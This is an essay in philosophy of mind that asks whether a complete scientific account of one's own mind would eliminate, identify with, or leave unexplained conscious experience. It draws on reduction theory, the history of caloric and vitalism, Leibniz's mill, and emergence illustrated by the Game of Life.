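# Would a complete explanation of your own mind explain consciousness away? Self-models, emergence and the difference between a mind and its description

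## What it would mean to explain your own mind completely

Philosophers of mind mostly use the word "consciousness" for experience, such as how coffee smells to the person drinking it or how a headache feels to the person who has it. Brain scientists explain things that look rather different, such as how cells in the eye respond to light or how stored information ends up in a spoken sentence. How the two fit together is an old question. In 1925, C. D. Broad set out seventeen possible views of how the mental relates to the physical. Following Broad's lead, *Consciousness and its Place in Nature* (Chalmers, 2002) lists six.

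In one version of the question, a person has a full and true scientific account of her own thinking, including why she says that she is conscious. Would this account show that her experience does not exist, show that her experience is the mechanism it describes, or leave her experience out?

### The apple and the account

In this thought experiment, a woman looks at a red apple while reading a complete account of her own processing on a screen beside it. The account is a true description, in mechanistic terms, of everything that produces her thoughts, judgments and reports. We can call her the informed subject.

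She gets a lot from the screen. She can follow how light bounces off the apple's skin onto her retina, how three kinds of cone cell respond to it in different proportions, and how later stages of her visual system compare those responses and sort the result as red. She can see why her attention went to the apple and passed over the table, how the colour enters her memory, and how her brain puts together the sentence "That's a red apple." The account also covers what she says about herself. If she remarks that there is something it is like to see that red, she can trace the remark back through the processes that led to it. She can do the same with the doubt that comes next, that surely no diagram could be the whole story. (Explaining why people have that doubt is what Chalmers, in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, calls the meta-problem.)

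The account on her screen describes cells, signals, comparisons and stored values. The word "experience" appears only in quotations of what she says. Nowhere does the account state that the process it describes is the redness she sees, or that there is no redness. If either conclusion follows from the account, she has to draw it herself. She has an advantage over most people who argue about this, since the apple is in front of her and she doesn't need to imagine or remember what red looks like.

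Nobody can build such a screen. Cleeremans, Mudrik and Seth (2025), in *Consciousness science*, still describe the biophysical basis of consciousness as a substantial challenge for this century's science. Imagining the screen lets us ask what would be left to settle if neuroscience succeeded.

A "complete" explanation of your own mind could mean several things. It could cover every mechanism, as a workshop manual covers every part of a type of car and how the parts interact. The manual applies equally to a parked car and a moving one, so it doesn't give the car's current state. A complete explanation could also include every current state, like the manual plus a reading from every gauge at this moment. Or it could let you work out every choice you will make, including whether you will eat an apple.

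These come apart. A meteorologist may know all the physics of storms and lack the temperature of most of the air, and with both in hand would still need to know what is about to blow in from beyond the edge of the map. The informed subject's choices likewise depend on what is about to happen to her, and one of the things happening to her is that she is reading the account. (Whether a mind can hold a complete account of itself at all is a question of its own.)

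To answer the question about experience, she needs to know the mechanisms and the current states that produce her thoughts and words about the apple, but not the forecast of what she will do. She could fully explain why she calls the apple red without being able to predict whether she will eat it. Much of the unease people feel about being completely explained is probably about the forecast, which is a worry about freedom more than about experience.

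### Some terms

A system has *phenomenal consciousness* if there is something it is like to be that system. The phrase goes back to a 1974 paper by the philosopher Thomas Nagel. There is something it is like to open an old wardrobe and smell mothballs. A smoke alarm also reacts to what is in the air, but most people assume there is nothing it is like to be one. In ordinary talk, "conscious" can also mean awake, able to report something, or deliberate. "Experience" here always means phenomenal consciousness.

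A *self-model* is a representation of a system's own states, body or processing that the system builds and uses. People use one when they scratch their nose in the dark. More than a century ago, the neurologists Head and Holmes proposed that the brain keeps a "postural schema". According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this schema encodes the relative position of the body's parts after each movement. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, in his lecture *Being No One*, uses "self-model" more narrowly, for a model of the whole system that contains it.

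*Introspection* is the way, or ways, in which a person forms judgments about her own current mental states. A man at a dull meeting can notice that he is bored. He can also infer it from seeing his reflection yawn in a window, but a colleague across the table could learn it in the same way. Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Introspection*, likewise notes that mirrors, psychology textbooks and readouts of brain activity can teach a person about her mind without introspection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out a condition that excludes any process that yields knowledge of other people's minds in the same manner. So the informed subject learns about herself in two ways at once. She introspects when she attends to how the apple looks to her, but when she reads the screen she does what any scientist with the same screen could do.

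The difference between *vehicle and content* affects what the informed subject should expect to find in the account. On a shopping list that reads "red peppers" in blue ink, the ink is the vehicle, the physical thing that represents, and the peppers are the content, the thing represented. Nobody is puzzled that the ink isn't red, but the same point is easier to miss with brains. A person who stares at a bright light may afterwards see a green patch, called an after-image, although nothing in her brain is green. U. T. Place, a British philosopher writing in the 1950s, blamed the resulting puzzlement on what he called the phenomenological fallacy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Theory* explains the fallacy as the assumption that when people describe their experience, they are reporting the actual state of affairs in some mysterious inner environment. If the informed subject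 searches the account for a red bit of brain, she is looking for a vehicle with the colour of its content, and she will not find one.

A *reductive explanation* explains some large-scale phenomenon wholly in terms of smaller-scale processes. For example, once a physiologist has described how the stomach and gut break food down and absorb it, digestion needs no further explanation. As Chalmers points out, the explanation only has to work for the system in question, even if other animals digest food differently.

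### Explaining what a mind does and why there is experience

To explain something reductively, scientists work out what it does, then find the mechanism that does it. On this view, a gene is whatever stores and passes on hereditary information. DNA does that, so explaining how DNA does it explains the gene. *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers, 1995) uses this method to separate two kinds of question about the mind.

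Chalmers's "easy problems" of consciousness include explaining how a person discriminates and categorises stimuli, integrates information, accesses her own internal states, reports on them, focuses attention and controls what she does. They are easy only in a relative sense, and Chalmers guessed that working out the details would take a century or two. But each concerns a function, in the broad sense of any causal role in producing behaviour, and it is clear that explaining a function means specifying a mechanism that plays that role.

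The "hard problem" is why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers argues that even if scientists explained how a brain discriminates, integrates and reports information, there would be a real further question about how that information is experienced. By contrast, if biologists have explained how DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, someone who objects that they have not explained how it is a gene has misunderstood the word "gene".

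One of Chalmers's examples is the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory. It holds that many specialised unconscious processors share a common workspace, and whatever reaches the workspace becomes available to all of them. The theory would explain how information becomes widely accessible inside a person and how she can report it. A defender may add that the information is experienced because it is globally accessible, but Chalmers still asks why global accessibility should give rise to experience.

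The informed subject has an answer to every easy problem. She knows how she tells red from green, how she attends to the apple, and why she says what she says. If the hard problem is real, she still has it, and she can't blame it on missing data or a gap in the physiology. If it isn't, something on the screen or something about the way she is thinking ought to make it go away.

### Four verdicts

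She looks up from the screen at the apple and wonders what has become of the redness. There are four things she might conclude.

She might conclude that experience has been *eliminated*. On this view, there is processing, and she firmly judges that it comes with a felt redness, but her judgment is wrong. Philosophers who think this are now mostly called illusionists, and the best known is Daniel Dennett. *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (Frankish, 2016) compares the situation to meeting someone who appears to move objects by thought alone. An investigator could accept the power as real and revise physics, accept it as real and look for a known force behind it, such as electromagnetism, or suspect a trick and try to find out how it works. Frankish recommends the last course for felt redness.

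Illusionists accept that the informed subject sees the apple, in the sense that her senses register it and she can act on that information. They also accept that felt redness seems real to her, and they think what needs explaining is why it seems that way. Some critics still read illusionists as denying consciousness itself, as Frankish (2024) notes in *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*.

She might conclude instead that her experience is identical with part of the mechanism. The explanation would then only redescribe something she already knew by having it. Place, Herbert Feigl and J. J. C. Smart each worked out a version of this view in the late 1950s and early 1960s. Place compared experience to lightning, which was still lightning after it turned out to be a motion of electric charges. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Feigl thought there was "only one reality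 which is represented in two different conceptual systems". Many later materialists, whom Chalmers calls type-B materialists, accept the identity but think nobody could work it out by reasoning from the physical facts alone. They think it has to be discovered, as chemists discovered that water is H2O.

Or she might find experience *left unexplained*. The account is true, the redness is real, and she still cannot see how one yields the other. The philosopher Joseph Levine named this the explanatory gap in 1983. Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that humans are "cognitively closed" to the solution, so the gap would stay open however much they learned. Others expect it to close one day. This verdict concerns what she can understand and leaves open what exists, so she can combine it with a belief in identity. Levine took a similar position, and Chalmers lists him among the type-B materialists.

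Finally, she might decide that experience is *a further fact*, which arises from her brain by a law of its own. Chalmers holds this position and calls it naturalistic dualism. In the nineteenth century Maxwell and others could not explain electromagnetism in mechanical terms, so they treated charge and electromagnetic forces as fundamental. Chalmers proposes to do the same with experience and to look for basic psychophysical laws that connect it to physical processes. These would supplement the laws of physics without interfering with them. On this view the account on the screen is correct but incomplete. If somebody added the missing laws, she could derive from the enlarged account that she is having an experience of red.

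### How philosophers divide

The best evidence of how many philosophers lean each way comes from a survey that PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, ran in 2009 and most recently in 2020. In 2020 its organisers invited 7,685 philosophers, nearly all of them in departments where people publish in English, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed it. Two of the questions bear closely on the four verdicts. One asked which theory of consciousness respondents favour, and the other asked about zombies, imaginary creatures physically identical to human beings but with no experience. The shares below, from PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, count everyone who accepts or leans toward an answer. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent.

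| Question | Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness (1,020 answers) | Functionalism | 33.0% |
| | Dualism | 22.0% |
| | Identity theory | 13.3% |
| | Panpsychism | 7.5% |
| | Eliminativism | 4.5% |
| | Other | 29.1% |
| Zombies (1,610 answers) | Conceivable but not metaphysically possible | 36.5% |
| | Metaphysically possible | 24.4% |
| | Inconceivable | 16.4% |
| | Other | 24.2% |

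Dualism matches the further-fact verdict, and panpsychism, the view that experience or something like it is a basic feature of matter everywhere, is close to it. Identity theory and eliminativism match the verdicts that share their names. No option on the list corresponds to "left unexplained". The closest is the most popular answer about zombies, that they are conceivable but impossible, because people who give it typically accept a gap in understanding but deny that there is one in the world.

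Functionalists are harder to place. They hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, which sounds like the identity verdict. But some of them think the word "conscious" just means having the right capacities for access, report and control, and Chalmers argues that they differ from eliminativists only in how they use the word. Both groups believe in those capacities and nothing further. The 4.5 percent for eliminativism may therefore understate how many philosophers think the informed subject has nothing left to explain. When the organisers asked directly whether there is a hard problem of consciousness, 62.4 percent of the 998 who answered leaned toward yes and 29.8 percent toward no.

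## When an explanation keeps a thing and when it removes it

In the nineteenth century physicists came to explain heat as the motion of small particles. This theory explained temperature, which people still believe in, but it also led physicists to stop believing in caloric, the weightless fluid that many chemists had taken heat to be. So the informed subject can't decide whether to go on believing in her redness just from the fact that it has an explanation.

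### Deriving old laws from new ones

The classical account of how one theory explains another comes from Ernest Nagel's *The Structure of Science* (1961). (Thomas Nagel, who wrote about what it is like to be something, is a different philosopher.) On this account, scientists reduce an older theory to a newer one by deducing the older theory's laws from the newer theory. But a deduction can't normally end in a word that was missing from its premises. For example, the postulates of mechanics mention mass, force and motion, but not temperature. Nagel therefore requires an added assumption that links the missing word to something in the newer theory ("connectability"), and he requires that the older laws then follow by logic ("derivability").

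Take a gas. The older science of heat includes a law which, in modern notation, runs

PV = NkT

where P is the pressure of the gas, V its volume, N the number of molecules, T the temperature measured from absolute zero, and k a constant. Now forget about temperature and suppose that the gas is a swarm of tiny elastic balls in a box. Each ball that bounces off a wall gives it a push. A ball moving twice as fast pushes twice as hard and comes back twice as often, so the pressure goes up with the square of the speed, as energy of motion does. If the balls fill the box evenly and move in every direction alike, Newton's laws give

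PV = ⅔NK

where K is the mean kinetic energy of a molecule. The two equations agree if K = (3/2)kT, which means that when the molecules' mean kinetic energy doubles, so does the temperature.

Somebody has to propose that last equation, because it doesn't follow from mechanics. Nagel points out that analyzing the word "temperature" wouldn't reveal it either. Someone who says the milk is at 10°C isn't talking about the energy of molecules, and may never have heard of them.

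Nagel thinks physicists would have given this proposal little weight if it had explained only the gas law. But when they allowed for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, they could derive a better law, van der Waals's, which also fits gases that aren't ideal. They could also work out how many molecules a litre of gas contains. They got much the same number from measurements of heat, the jiggling of particles suspended in a liquid, and the structure of crystals.

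The informed subject may have been bothered that the word "experience" appears on her screen only in quotations. On Nagel's account she needn't be, since "temperature" is missing from mechanics for the same ordinary reason. Nagel discusses a case close to hers. If scientists found the full physical, chemical and physiological conditions for headaches, they would have explained headaches, but they would not have shown that headaches are illusory.

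This gives her only limited reassurance, because a dualist can accept a law that headaches occur whenever such-and-such happens in the brain. Nagel's conditions don't specify when she may go further and say that the headache *is* what happens in the brain.

### How good a likeness

Paul Churchland (1985), in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States*, offers a way to tell whether an explanation keeps a thing or removes it. Churchland starts from the fact that most of the theories scientists have reduced are false, which is a problem for Nagel's model. Planets don't move in exact ellipses and falling bodies don't accelerate quite uniformly, so if Newton's theory strictly entailed that they did, it would be false as well. A physicist can avoid this by adding a simplifying assumption, for example that a planet's mass is negligible beside the sun's, and attributing the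 error to that assumption. This doesn't work when the older theory is about something that doesn't exist, such as caloric, because no true law links it to anything.

Churchland concludes that scientists deduce only an image of the older theory, not the theory itself. The image is a set of laws, written in the newer theory's vocabulary, with roughly the same pattern as the older laws. Scientists then list which words to swap for which. For the gas law, the image is PV = ⅔NK, and the list pairs "mean kinetic energy" with "temperature". Making such a list doesn't require supposing that the older word refers to anything.

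Whether to claim an identity depends on how closely the image matches the old theory. Churchland calls a reduction smooth when most of the old principles have close counterparts and scientists didn't need wildly false assumptions to get them. We may then say that temperature in a gas is mean kinetic energy, or that light is electromagnetic waves. When the match is poor, we say that what the old theory described never existed.

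We treat eyewitness reports in much the same way. Suppose a woman reports that a tall man of about forty, with a limp and a green coat, took her bicycle. If the police find that the thief is tall, forty and limping but has a blue coat, they will still say that she saw him. If they find that a flood carried the bicycle off, they will say that there was no such thief.

Some explanations neither clearly keep a thing nor clearly remove it. Paul Churchland and Patricia Churchland (1999), in *Intertheoretic Reduction*, describe a spectrum from smooth reduction to outright elimination, with Newton's mechanics somewhere between the two. At low speeds, the laws of Einstein's special theory of relativity are practically indistinguishable from Newton's, but the theory rules out mass and length as Newton understood them, as properties a body has regardless of who measures it.

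### What happened to caloric

Caloric is a good test of this idea because the theory was successful. The French chemist Lavoisier described caloric as an elastic fluid that could not be created or destroyed. Its particles repelled each other and were drawn to ordinary matter. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, credit the theory with explaining, among other things, why bodies expand when heated. More caloric in a body meant more repulsion inside it, which pushed it outwards. On the modern theory, more kinetic energy means that the molecules collide harder and more often with the body's boundaries, which also pushes it outwards. The two explanations have the same structure, with kinetic energy in place of caloric.

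The chemist Joseph Black found that ice stays at the same temperature while it melts, however much heat goes into it. Black explained this by proposing that caloric combined with the particles of water and became "latent", so that a thermometer no longer registered it. Physicists still speak of latent heat, but they now think the energy goes into breaking the bonds between molecules.

Caloric even helped explain the speed of sound. According to *Laplace and the Speed of Sound*, Newton calculated 979 feet per second, and later experiments convinced him that this was too low. Laplace reasoned that a sound wave squeezes the air it passes through, which releases latent caloric and warms the air, and sound travels faster in warmer air. The warming is real, and physicists still use Laplace's correction, though they no longer believe in a caloric fluid.

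Scientists gave up caloric, the fluid that heat was thought to be, because of friction. Mendoza (1961), in *A sketch for a history of early thermodynamics*, recounts the standard story, in which Count Rumford's experiments on boring cannon (1798) and Humphry Davy's on rubbing ice (1799) showed that work can create heat. If heat were an indestructible fluid, a cannon should eventually have run out of it. Even so, about half a century passed before James Joule accurately measured how much heat a given amount of work produces. Votsis and Schurz think the growing success of the rival theory did more to end belief in caloric than the experiments that were hard to reconcile with it.

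We don't say that caloric turned out to be kinetic energy, because people who believed in caloric held above all that it was a substance whose total amount never changed. Kinetic energy isn't a substance, and a steam engine uses up heat to do work. The two play similar roles in explaining expansion, so some of the pattern survives, but nothing in the new theory fits the description of the fluid.

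Philosophers dispute how much of the caloric theory's success came from the parts that survived. Votsis and Schurz argue that the theory succeeded because its structure was right. Hasok Chang argues in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents* (2003) that the discarded beliefs about a material fluid were central to its successes. If Chang is right, people can explain things well for decades by appeal to something that doesn't exist. Drivers say they braked because the light looked red to them, and on Chang's view the usefulness of that explanation wouldn't guarantee that felt redness is real.

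Chemists proposed a fluid called caloric to explain why things get hot and cold. Rejecting caloric did not mean rejecting warmth, because things still got hot and cold.

### Lightning and the brain

U. T. Place applied the same kind of thinking to consciousness well before Churchland. In *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), he asks how people decide that two sets of observations are observations of one event. Correlation isn't enough, since the tides keep step with the phases of the moon and nobody thinks the two are the same event. But physicists did conclude that lightning is a motion of electric charges and nothing else. Place's explanation is that their theory accounts directly for what an ordinary observer sees, because a discharge through the air gives off the light that leads her to report a flash.

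Place applies the same standard to experience. If physiologists can explain a person's reports of her experience by what is going on in her brain, we may say that the experience is a brain process. They don't need to find anything in the brain with the properties she describes, and expecting to find it is what Place calls the phenomenological fallacy. If a stationary light looks to her as if it is moving, physiologists only have to show that her brain is doing the sort of thing it normally does when a light really moves, which is why she reports movement.

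By this standard, the informed subject should accept the identity immediately, since her account explains every report she makes. But the standard is too easy to meet. Suppose a man reports seeing his dead uncle on the landing, when what he saw was a coat on a hook in the half-light. The coat directly explains his report, but it doesn't follow that his uncle is a coat. Lightning differs because most of what people believed about it (it is bright and sudden, it strikes tall trees, and thunder follows it) is true of the electrical discharge. So Place's standard also needs something like Churchland's smoothness.

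J. J. C. Smart, whom Place won over to the theory, took on the objections. Smart, in *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959), claims that a sensation and a brain process are strictly one thing, as 7 and the smallest prime number greater than 5 are. One objection is that a peasant who knows nothing about brains can talk perfectly well about aches and pains. Smart answers that the peasant can also talk about lightning and know nothing of electricity. (Smart took the identity to be something that might have been otherwise, which Saul Kripke later denied that any such identity could be.)

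The objection that worried Smart most was about properties. Even if seeing red is a brain process, the person seems to recognise it by its redness, a quality that the physiologist's description leaves out. Smart replies that her report is "topic-neutral", meaning that it leaves open whether what she reports is physical or non-physical. When someone reports a yellowish-orange after-image, she means roughly that something is going on in her like what goes on when she really sees an orange in good light. In the same way, I can truly say that someone is in the room without knowing that it is the doctor.

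For this to work, people must be able to notice that two things are alike without being able to say how, and Smart admitted he wasn't sure they can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* reports a different objection from Chalmers. If "something is going on" covers anything at all, it leaves out what the person meant, and if it covers only experiences, it brings back what Smart was trying to do without. The informed subject will probably side with Chalmers. Asked how seeing the apple is like seeing a ripe tomato, she'll say that they both look red, not that they are alike in some way she can't name.

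Smart didn't think an experiment could settle the matter, because every possible observation fits the rival view, epiphenomenalism, equally well. Epiphenomenalists hold that brain processes produce experiences, which themselves have no effects. Smart compared this view to the nineteenth-century naturalist Philip Gosse's idea that God made the world about 6,000 years ago with the fossils already in the rocks. Nobody can refute Gosse's theory, but it leaves millions of facts unexplained for no gain. Smart thought the same of laws linking experiences to brains, and found it incredible that a basic law of nature could mention an arrangement of billions of neurons. Smart had also considered the comparison with electromagnetism that Chalmers later drew, and expected any new basic laws to be about simple things such as particles.

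### Octopuses and plasmas

Hilary Putnam raised another difficulty in the 1960s. If pain is a particular kind of activity in human nerve cells, an octopus can't be in pain, because its nervous system is so different from ours. Yet it seems quite possible that octopuses feel pain. Philosophers call this the multiple realisability objection, because the idea is that many different physical states can produce, or realise, the same mental state.

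Functionalists can answer that pain is whatever state is caused by injury and makes an animal pull away and avoid the cause in future. One process may play this role in a person and another in an octopus. David Lewis used this idea to argue that experiences are physical states. He held that an experience is defined by its typical causes and effects, and that physical states turn out to have those causes and effects. Anyone who accepts his definition doesn't need Smart's appeal to simplicity.

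Churchland and Churchland add that temperature is in the same position. Strictly, it is mean kinetic energy only in a gas. In a solid, the energy of the vibrating particles keeps switching between kinetic and potential. A very hot plasma has no molecules left, and in a vacuum temperature depends on the mix of wavelengths in the radiation passing through. Physicists still treat temperature as explainable. They identify it with something different in each case, and all of these count as temperature because they obey the same laws about how hot and cold things come into balance.

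This deals with the octopus, so the informed subject needs an identity only for creatures built like her. But the different kinds of temperature all count as temperature because of what they do. If the same is true of the different kinds of pain, then explaining what pain does is enough to explain pain. Anyone who thinks there is a hard problem will disagree.

### The comparison with life

Many biologists once believed that chemistry could not explain life and that living things must contain a vital spirit, but almost no scientist believes this now. In *Facing Backwards on the Problem of Consciousness* (1996), Dennett imagines a vitalist who grants that biologists will explain reproduction, growth, metabolism and self-repair, but calls these the easy problems and life itself the hard one. We would tell the vitalist that there is nothing left to explain, and Dennett thinks we should tell Chalmers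 the same.

Chalmers replies in *Moving Forward on the Problem of Consciousness* (1997) that real vitalists asked "How could a mere physical system perform these complex functions?", not why life comes along with the functions. Biochemists answered the vitalists' question by showing how a physical system performs them.

The history supports Chalmers on this point. *Might Overcoming the Explanatory Gap Be Like Overcoming Vitalism?* (LaPorte, 2008) examines the claim that only living tissue can make organic chemicals. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a component of urine, in the laboratory. The chemist Berzelius answered that urea must not be fully organic. Others worried that Wöhler had got one of the ingredients from an animal's horn. In 1845 Hermann Kolbe made acetic acid from purely inorganic materials, and vitalists gradually retreated to smaller claims. Decades after Wöhler's work,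 Pasteur was still arguing that fermentation needs a living organism. These were all claims about what chemicals can do, and chemists could test them.

LaPorte thinks pain differs from digestion. Nobody can sensibly accept the chemistry of a working stomach and deny that digestion has taken place. But if a soldier with a brain injury tasted beer whenever certain nerve fibres normally associated with pain fired, scientists would revise their list of which firings go with which feelings and could leave the rest of their physiology unchanged.

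The soldier is a weaker example than it looks, because the injury is only part of the physiology. A complete account of this soldier would differ from a complete account of someone in pain. To show that experience isn't like digestion, LaPorte needs two people with the same complete account but different experiences, and whether that is possible is part of the dispute.

Dennett claims that the functions of consciousness are what make us wonder at it, whether we realise it or not, so his argument doesn't depend on what vitalists thought. He lists delight, distraction, foreboding and being moved to tears by a memory, and holds that if you set aside everything such states do, all that remains is a conviction that there is something left to wonder about. Garrett (2006), in *What the History of Vitalism Teaches Us About Consciousness*, also defends the comparison with vitalism and recommends scepticism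 about the hard problem. The informed subject can test Dennett's claim on herself, because she has all the functions explained. If she still wonders about the redness after that, Chalmers will say she is wondering about the redness itself, and Dennett will say she has only the conviction left.

### A test

We can put these cases together into a test that works for most things:

1. List what people believed about the thing before the explanation came along.
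2. Look for something in the new account of which most of the list is true. If you find it, the explanation has told you what the thing is.
3. If you don't find it, ask whether people believed in the thing only in order to explain something else. If so, drop it and keep the something else, as physicists dropped caloric and kept warmth.
4. If people had other good reasons to believe in it, either the account is the wrong one or the thing is basic.

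Step 4 happens too. Churchland and Churchland recall that nineteenth-century physicists tried to explain starlight by chemistry and mechanics, which could have kept a star shining for a few tens of millions of years at most, while geologists had evidence that the Earth was far older. Physicists still treated starlight as something to explain, and nuclear physics eventually explained it. Physicists also expected to reduce electromagnetism to the mechanics of an invisible medium, the aether, but after 1905 they accepted it as fundamental.

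The informed subject can list several features of redness. Ripe apples cause it, darkness removes it, it catches her eye, and it is more like orange than green. Science explains these features well. Churchland and Churchland point to a theory of colour vision that arranges colours in a three-dimensional space by similarity and predicts the main forms of colour blindness as the loss of a dimension.

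Her list also has an item that says there is something it is like for her to see red. The account on her screen explains why she put it there, but she can't find anything on the screen that it obviously describes. If the item is one belief about redness among many, she can treat it like the green coat, as a detail the witness got wrong, and say that redness is the brain process. The witness could not have been wrong about the theft in that way, because a tall man of forty with a limp isn't the thief if he never touched the bicycle. The informed subject can use the test to count how many items on her list have a match, but she has to decide for herself whether this item is a detail, like the coat, or essential, like the theft.

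## Levels of organisation and two kinds of emergence

The informed subject has looked for redness among cells, signals and stored values, and hasn't found anything the word obviously describes. She may be looking at too small a scale. Nobody finds a traffic jam by taking a car apart, because a jam is something many cars do together. Scientists and philosophers often say that things like this "emerge" from their parts, and many say the same about consciousness.

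### Leibniz's mill

In section 17 of the *Monadology* (1714), the German philosopher Leibniz asks us to imagine a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until we could walk around inside it as we might in a mill. He says we would find parts pushing on other parts, and never anything that explains a perception. He concludes that perception must belong to something without parts.

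Leibniz didn't think a closer look would help. In a 1702 letter discussed in Duncan's *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, he wrote that even eyes sharp enough to see the smallest parts of a body would get us no further, because a mill differs from a finer machine only in "greater and less". In a 1710 passage that Dennett quotes in *The Zombic Hunch* (2001), he adds that with finer senses we would see another coarse machine.

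Part of Leibniz's case depended on his own definition of perception. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz's Philosophy of Mind*, he thought that a perception represents many things in one indivisible subject, and that matter is always divisible. A materialist has no reason to accept this definition. Duncan thinks Leibniz knew that, and so argued to his opponents instead that shapes and motions don't naturally combine to produce thought, because we can't conceive of them doing so.

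Leibniz used the same reasoning about gravity. Nobody could explain mechanically how one body attracts another across empty space, so he inferred that matter has no such power. Matter does have that power, although he was right that pushes couldn't explain it. Duncan points out that this mistake doesn't refute the argument about minds, but it does show how hard it is to judge what nobody could ever explain. A dualist may also like the comparison, since Newton's followers ended up treating gravity as a basic force.

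John Searle thought that Leibniz was looking at the wrong level. If we walked among water molecules the size of millstones, we wouldn't find anything that explained liquidity, yet water is liquid. *Leibniz's Mill*, an essay from 2011, reports the philosopher Charles Landesman's reply that we could climb a hill and watch the molecules slide past each other. If that is what "liquidity" means, we would have seen it. If "liquidity" means how water looks and feels, we wouldn't have seen it, but that isn't a property of the water alone. From a hill above a giant brain, we could watch waves of activity cross from one region to another and still ask whether anyone was feeling anything.

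Perhaps we would be watching a feeling and not recognise it. Landesman thinks that saying so assumes materialism is true. But Leibniz also makes an assumption, that we would recognise a perception if we saw one from outside. Someone who knew water only by touch could watch those molecules for a week without thinking of wetness. So the view from the hill can't settle the matter unless we know what it takes for something to be present at a larger scale. We can see this exactly in much simpler systems.

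### A glider, step by step

The mathematician John Conway devised the Game of Life, which runs by itself on a grid of squares. Each square is either alive or dead and has eight neighbours. At every step, a dead square with exactly three live neighbours comes alive. A live square survives if it has two or three live neighbours and otherwise dies. Here is one pattern, with # for a live square:

```
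step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At step 0 the top and bottom-left live squares each have only one live neighbour, so they die. The other three survive. Two dead squares have exactly three live neighbours and come alive, one at the left of the second row and one in the fourth row. In each later step, two squares also die and two come alive. By step 4 the original shape is back, one square further down and one further to the right.

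Enthusiasts call this a glider and say that it travels, although no square moves and the rule involves only a square and its neighbours. Anyone who knows which squares are alive at each step knows where the glider is. No extra law connects the squares to the glider, and it would make no sense to accept all the facts about the squares and still wonder whether the glider was there.

### Weak emergence

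Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines the term for systems made of small parts that change according to a rule. The system also has external conditions, such as its starting state and any later input from outside. A large-scale property of the system is weakly emergent if you can derive it from the rule and the conditions, but only by simulation, which means applying the rule over and over and looking at the result.

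The path of a lone glider fails this test. Once you have seen four steps you know that the pattern repeats, so you can work out that after four million steps it will be a million squares down and a million to the right. The R pentomino, another pattern of five live squares, is much harder to predict. It throws off gliders and debris, and as far as anyone knows, the only way to find out if it keeps growing for ever is to run the game. People who ran it found that the debris settles down after 1,103 steps, in an area of 51 by 109 squares. It is usually just as hard to predict whether a random scatter of live squares will soon produce a glider. In one of Bedau's examples a glider was forming by step 26, and in another there was still none at step 115.

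Bedau insists that the need to simulate has nothing to do with human limitations, since even an immensely fast calculator would have to run the simulation, though it would finish sooner than we do. For the game as a whole, there is a proof that no single method can predict, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down. Conway showed that suitable arrangements of gliders can work as a general-purpose computer, so such a method would also predict whether any given program will ever stop, which Alan Turing had proved impossible.

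*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports Wilson's objection that a definition based on what can't be derived describes our knowledge rather than the world. Chalmers defines weak emergence in openly psychological terms, as large-scale facts being unexpected given the small-scale rules. The glider is weakly emergent by that definition. All sides agree that the small-scale facts fix the large-scale ones, which is what matters for the informed subject.

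Large-scale facts can still be worth knowing for their own sake. Norman Packard wrote a simulation of creatures that search a flat world for food, with genes that control how each creature responds to what it senses. In a later version, each creature also had a gene for its own mutation rate. The program doesn't specify what the rate should be, but natural selection tended to bring it down to between one in a thousand and one in a hundred. When the experimenters scrambled every creature's food-finding genes at step 333,333, mutation rates jumped, then dropped back after the population had learned to find food again. A reader could study the code, and even a log of every birth and death, without noticing these changes in the mutation rate.

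The same is true of the account on the informed subject's screen. A list of every signal in her brain needn't include the sentence "She is losing interest in the apple." If her losing interest is weakly emergent, the list is still enough to determine it, and she could work it out by simulating the processes and grouping the results. Explaining her interest this way wouldn't remove it.

### Strong emergence

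In *Varieties of Emergence*, Chalmers (2002) calls a large-scale phenomenon strongly emergent if truths about it don't follow, even in principle, from truths about the small scale.

Philosophers discussed emergence before it had that name. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties*, John Stuart Mill held that some organised things obey laws that supplement the basic physical ones. In 1920 Samuel Alexander wrote that life is a new quality that an investigator has to accept with "natural piety" because it has no explanation. C. D. Broad called the laws that connect one level to the next "trans-ordinal laws". In 1925 he imagined an archangel with unlimited mathematical ability who could work out the structure of ammonia from facts about atoms but could not predict how ammonia smells.

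Broad thought that ordinary chemistry was full of strong emergence, and that nobody could deduce how silver chloride behaves from the separate properties of silver and chlorine. Within a few years physicists began to explain chemical bonds with quantum mechanics, which undermined that example. His claim that nobody could deduce the smell of ammonia from its chemical structure has held up better.

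Chalmers thinks consciousness is the only clear case of strong emergence. Part of Chalmers's argument is that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of brains couldn't deduce what it is like to see red. Chalmers expects that a being with unlimited powers of reasoning, given all the physical facts and all the facts about consciousness, could deduce everything else, including chemistry, biology and economics.

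Paul Churchland thinks deducibility is the wrong thing to ask for. He notes in *Reduction, Qualia, and the Direct Introspection of Brain States* that you can deduce from a theory of water molecules that water scatters light of certain wavelengths, but not that it is blue. It doesn't follow that the blueness of water is something extra, because "blue" is a word that some people happen to use, and a theory of water shouldn't have to predict their vocabulary.

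This seems right about water, but Chalmers has an answer. The being with unlimited powers starts with the facts about consciousness, so it knows which wavelengths look blue to people and can deduce the blueness from the scattering. The remaining dispute is about the look itself, and whether our word for it is also just local vocabulary.

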